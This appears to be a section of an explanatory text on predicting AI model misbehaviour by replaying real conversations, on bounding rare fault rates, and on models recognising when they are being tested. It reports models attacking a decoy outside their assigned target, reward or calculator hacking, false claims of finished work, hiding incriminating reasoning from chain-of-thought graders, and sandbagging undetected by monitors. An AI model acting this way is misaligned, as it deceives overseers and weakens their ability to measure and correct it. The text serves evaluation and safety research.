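A chat model needs little more than the conversation to write its next reply, but an agent's next step also depends on what its tools return. If the May version looks up a booking during a replay, the company has to show it the booking as it stood on the day of the original conversation. The company also can't let an untested version pay real refunds, since that could cause the harm the replay is meant to forecast.

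Williams and colleagues had another model write the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's programming agent, running on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had not yet released, replayed the sessions while GPT-5.4 imitated the tools. The imitator could consult four sources:

- the original session, so that it could give the same answer to the same request, including any error message
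- the code as it stood at the time, in a closed environment where it could run commands
- a database of tool responses from other sessions
- network services that it could read but not change

A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested the simulations' realism by trying to tell the real ending of a session from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of the four sources, and 49.5% when the imitator had all four. Guessing would give 50%. As in the Generalized Turing Test, the result depends on the judge's ability, and here the judge and the imitator used the same model. The rates of misbehaviour are more convincing evidence. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates were close to those in the real ones.

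OpenAI has since applied the method to a newer model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from customers' and treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use.

The graders identified this misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so part of the 53% could come from less revealing reasoning instead of better conduct. However, tests that count actions point to a real improvement. On very hard hacking tasks, Sol in 55.4% of attempts attacked a decoy that the testers had planted outside the assigned target, while Astra never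 did.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's recent conversations, so OpenAI's researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

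Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. For each fault, they ranked the models by its rate in WildChat replays and by its rate in real use. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so the replays capture some differences between models as well as which faults are common to all of them. The replays also showed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although the old conversations contain no example of it.

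For six faults that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as false claims about finished work, the method's errors were about 37 times larger than for the other faults. WildChat is poorly suited to these six because its conversations are short. About two-thirds of those in the sample have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding doubts without seeing its reasoning.

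Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained any misconduct. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the ranking from WildChat closely matched the ranking from Petri, with a rank correlation of 0.973. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday faults may predict dangerous ones, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, but they do not choose between these explanations. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Other developers' real misconduct rates are private, so nobody has checked the forecasts for their models.

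### Rare faults and the 3/n rule

A replay can reveal a fault only if the fault occurs in the sample. Suppose Tern's May version replays n conversations and the grader finds no false promise of compensation. The real rate p could still be above zero. If the replays are independent, the probability that none of them contains the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

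(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 1,000 replays without a fault, the bound is 3 in 1,000. If Tern handles 40,000 conversations a year, it could still make 120 false promises. After 100,000 replays, the bound is 3 in 100,000, or about one false promise a year.

The rule assumes a grader that never misses a fault. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also applies only to conversations like those in the sample, so it doesn't bound the fault rate after the company adds a new route or connects Tern to a telephone line.

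OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and some risks are much rarer. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Putting an upper bound of one in ten million on its rate would take 30 million replays without a fault.

Finding an unknown kind of fault is harder than counting a known one, because one odd reply among hundreds of thousands may go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new fault that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then expect to find any fault more common than about 1 in 35,000, whereas the 3/n rule would give about 1 in 233,000. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The evidence that the audit works is thin because it rests on one fairly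 common fault, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later showed that auditing replays would have found it before release.

A developer needs fewer replays if it knows which conversations could contain a fault. Suppose 1% of Tern's conversations are about group refunds, and false promises occur only in those. If 3,000 replays of group refunds contain no false promise, the bound is 0.1% for those conversations and 0.001% for all conversations. A random sample would need 300,000 replays to reach the same bound. Williams and colleagues suggest targeted sampling like this for future versions, but it can't help with a fault that occurs where nobody expects it. They and OpenAI therefore want to keep adversarial tests alongside the replays.

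### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters if the model then behaves differently. Suppose Tern grants 2% of improper refund requests when it recognises a test and 10% when it does not. If it recognises 90% of tests but mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate will be 2.8% in tests and 9.6% in real use. More test questions would make the estimate of 2.8% more precise but would not bring it closer to 9.6%.

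Every stand-in built from test answers would have the same error. A written profile would describe Tern as stricter than it is, and a curve fitted to the answers would predict too few refunds. Comparing two snapshots would not help if both recognised the test. A replay should be less prone to it because the opening of the conversation is real.

Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from real use or a test. One monitor searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested on its alignment, or whether it acts as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

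| Source | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
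| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

By all three measures, replays seemed about as realistic as real conversations. The designed tests were easy to recognise as tests, often because of their format, such as an exam question or a request for a file called solution.py. The 5% of real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

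This comparison used GPT-5.2's replays of its own conversations. In a forecast, another model wrote the earlier replies, and the candidate might detect that they are not its own. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 offer some reassurance. One of the 20 tracked categories covered cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it is in an evaluation. GPT-5.4 did this at similar rates in replays of GPT-5.2's conversations (2.7 per 100,000) and in real replies (2.2 per 100,000).

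Models also fail to recognise replays as tests partly because most replays are ordinary conversations. Few ChatGPT users give the model a chance to sabotage its developer's safety research, so replays reveal little about whether it would. Testing for that requires an invented situation, which is easier for the model to recognise as a test.

### Awareness in newer models

Concern grew in autumn 2025 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests of some kind, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to this awareness (Fortune, 2025). Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn said in a talk that November, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), that awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental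 model.

Developers' reports from 2026 describe the same problem in newer models. Anthropic found "concerning hints" related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, called the rates in Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized", and reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra voiced much more awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. These results don't form a single trend, because they come from different tests and depend on how much a model writes about its reasoning.

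A model's wording can also affect the count of its comments about being tested. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these comments than Opus 4.6. According to hugobowne's notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's explanation is that Mythos Preview refused more often and phrased its refusals differently, with no large change in how it reasoned about tests.

A model's awareness that it is being tested does not by itself make a result wrong, so researchers also test the effect of changing that awareness. In his talk, Hobbhahn said that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed awareness and decreased when they added it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports that suppressing the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent being in a test modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. But Anthropic points out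 that suspecting a test may be one way the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing the suspicion would also weaken a defence that works in real use.

A model could also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, since it may see no harm in breaking a rule if nothing is real. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's "Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware". A developer therefore can't correct its test results just by adding a safety margin in one direction.

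### The developers' replies

Anthropic discussed the problem in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, which covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

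According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026), the Risk Report also warns that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that the methods for measuring this are imperfect. A model might "sandbag", deliberately doing badly in a test of dangerous abilities, to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring.

Anthropic has responded first by making its tests more realistic, basing scenarios on real internal transcripts and giving them realistic infrastructure. These scenarios partly resemble OpenAI's replays, but they can also include a temptation that the original transcript lacked. Second, Anthropic keeps lines of argument that do not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use. Kumari notes that the report identifies a similar weakness in monitoring, because models may also understand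 it better than researchers think.

OpenAI also relies on monitoring, and now checks all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour when outside customers use the model. But Astra's system card reports that the model, when instructed to underperform in tests, could do so without the monitors detecting it. On 9 September, OpenAI updated the card to caution that the absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

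Whether a model recognises a test without saying so remains the hardest thing to measure. Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog how it chose case studies in which the model never mentioned a test, and concedes that this falls far short of settling whether the model recognised one. OpenAI's figures for replays have the same limitation. Two of its three measures count only what the model writes in its chain of thought. The third shows what a separate copy can recognise when asked to look, which may differ from what the model noticed while answering.
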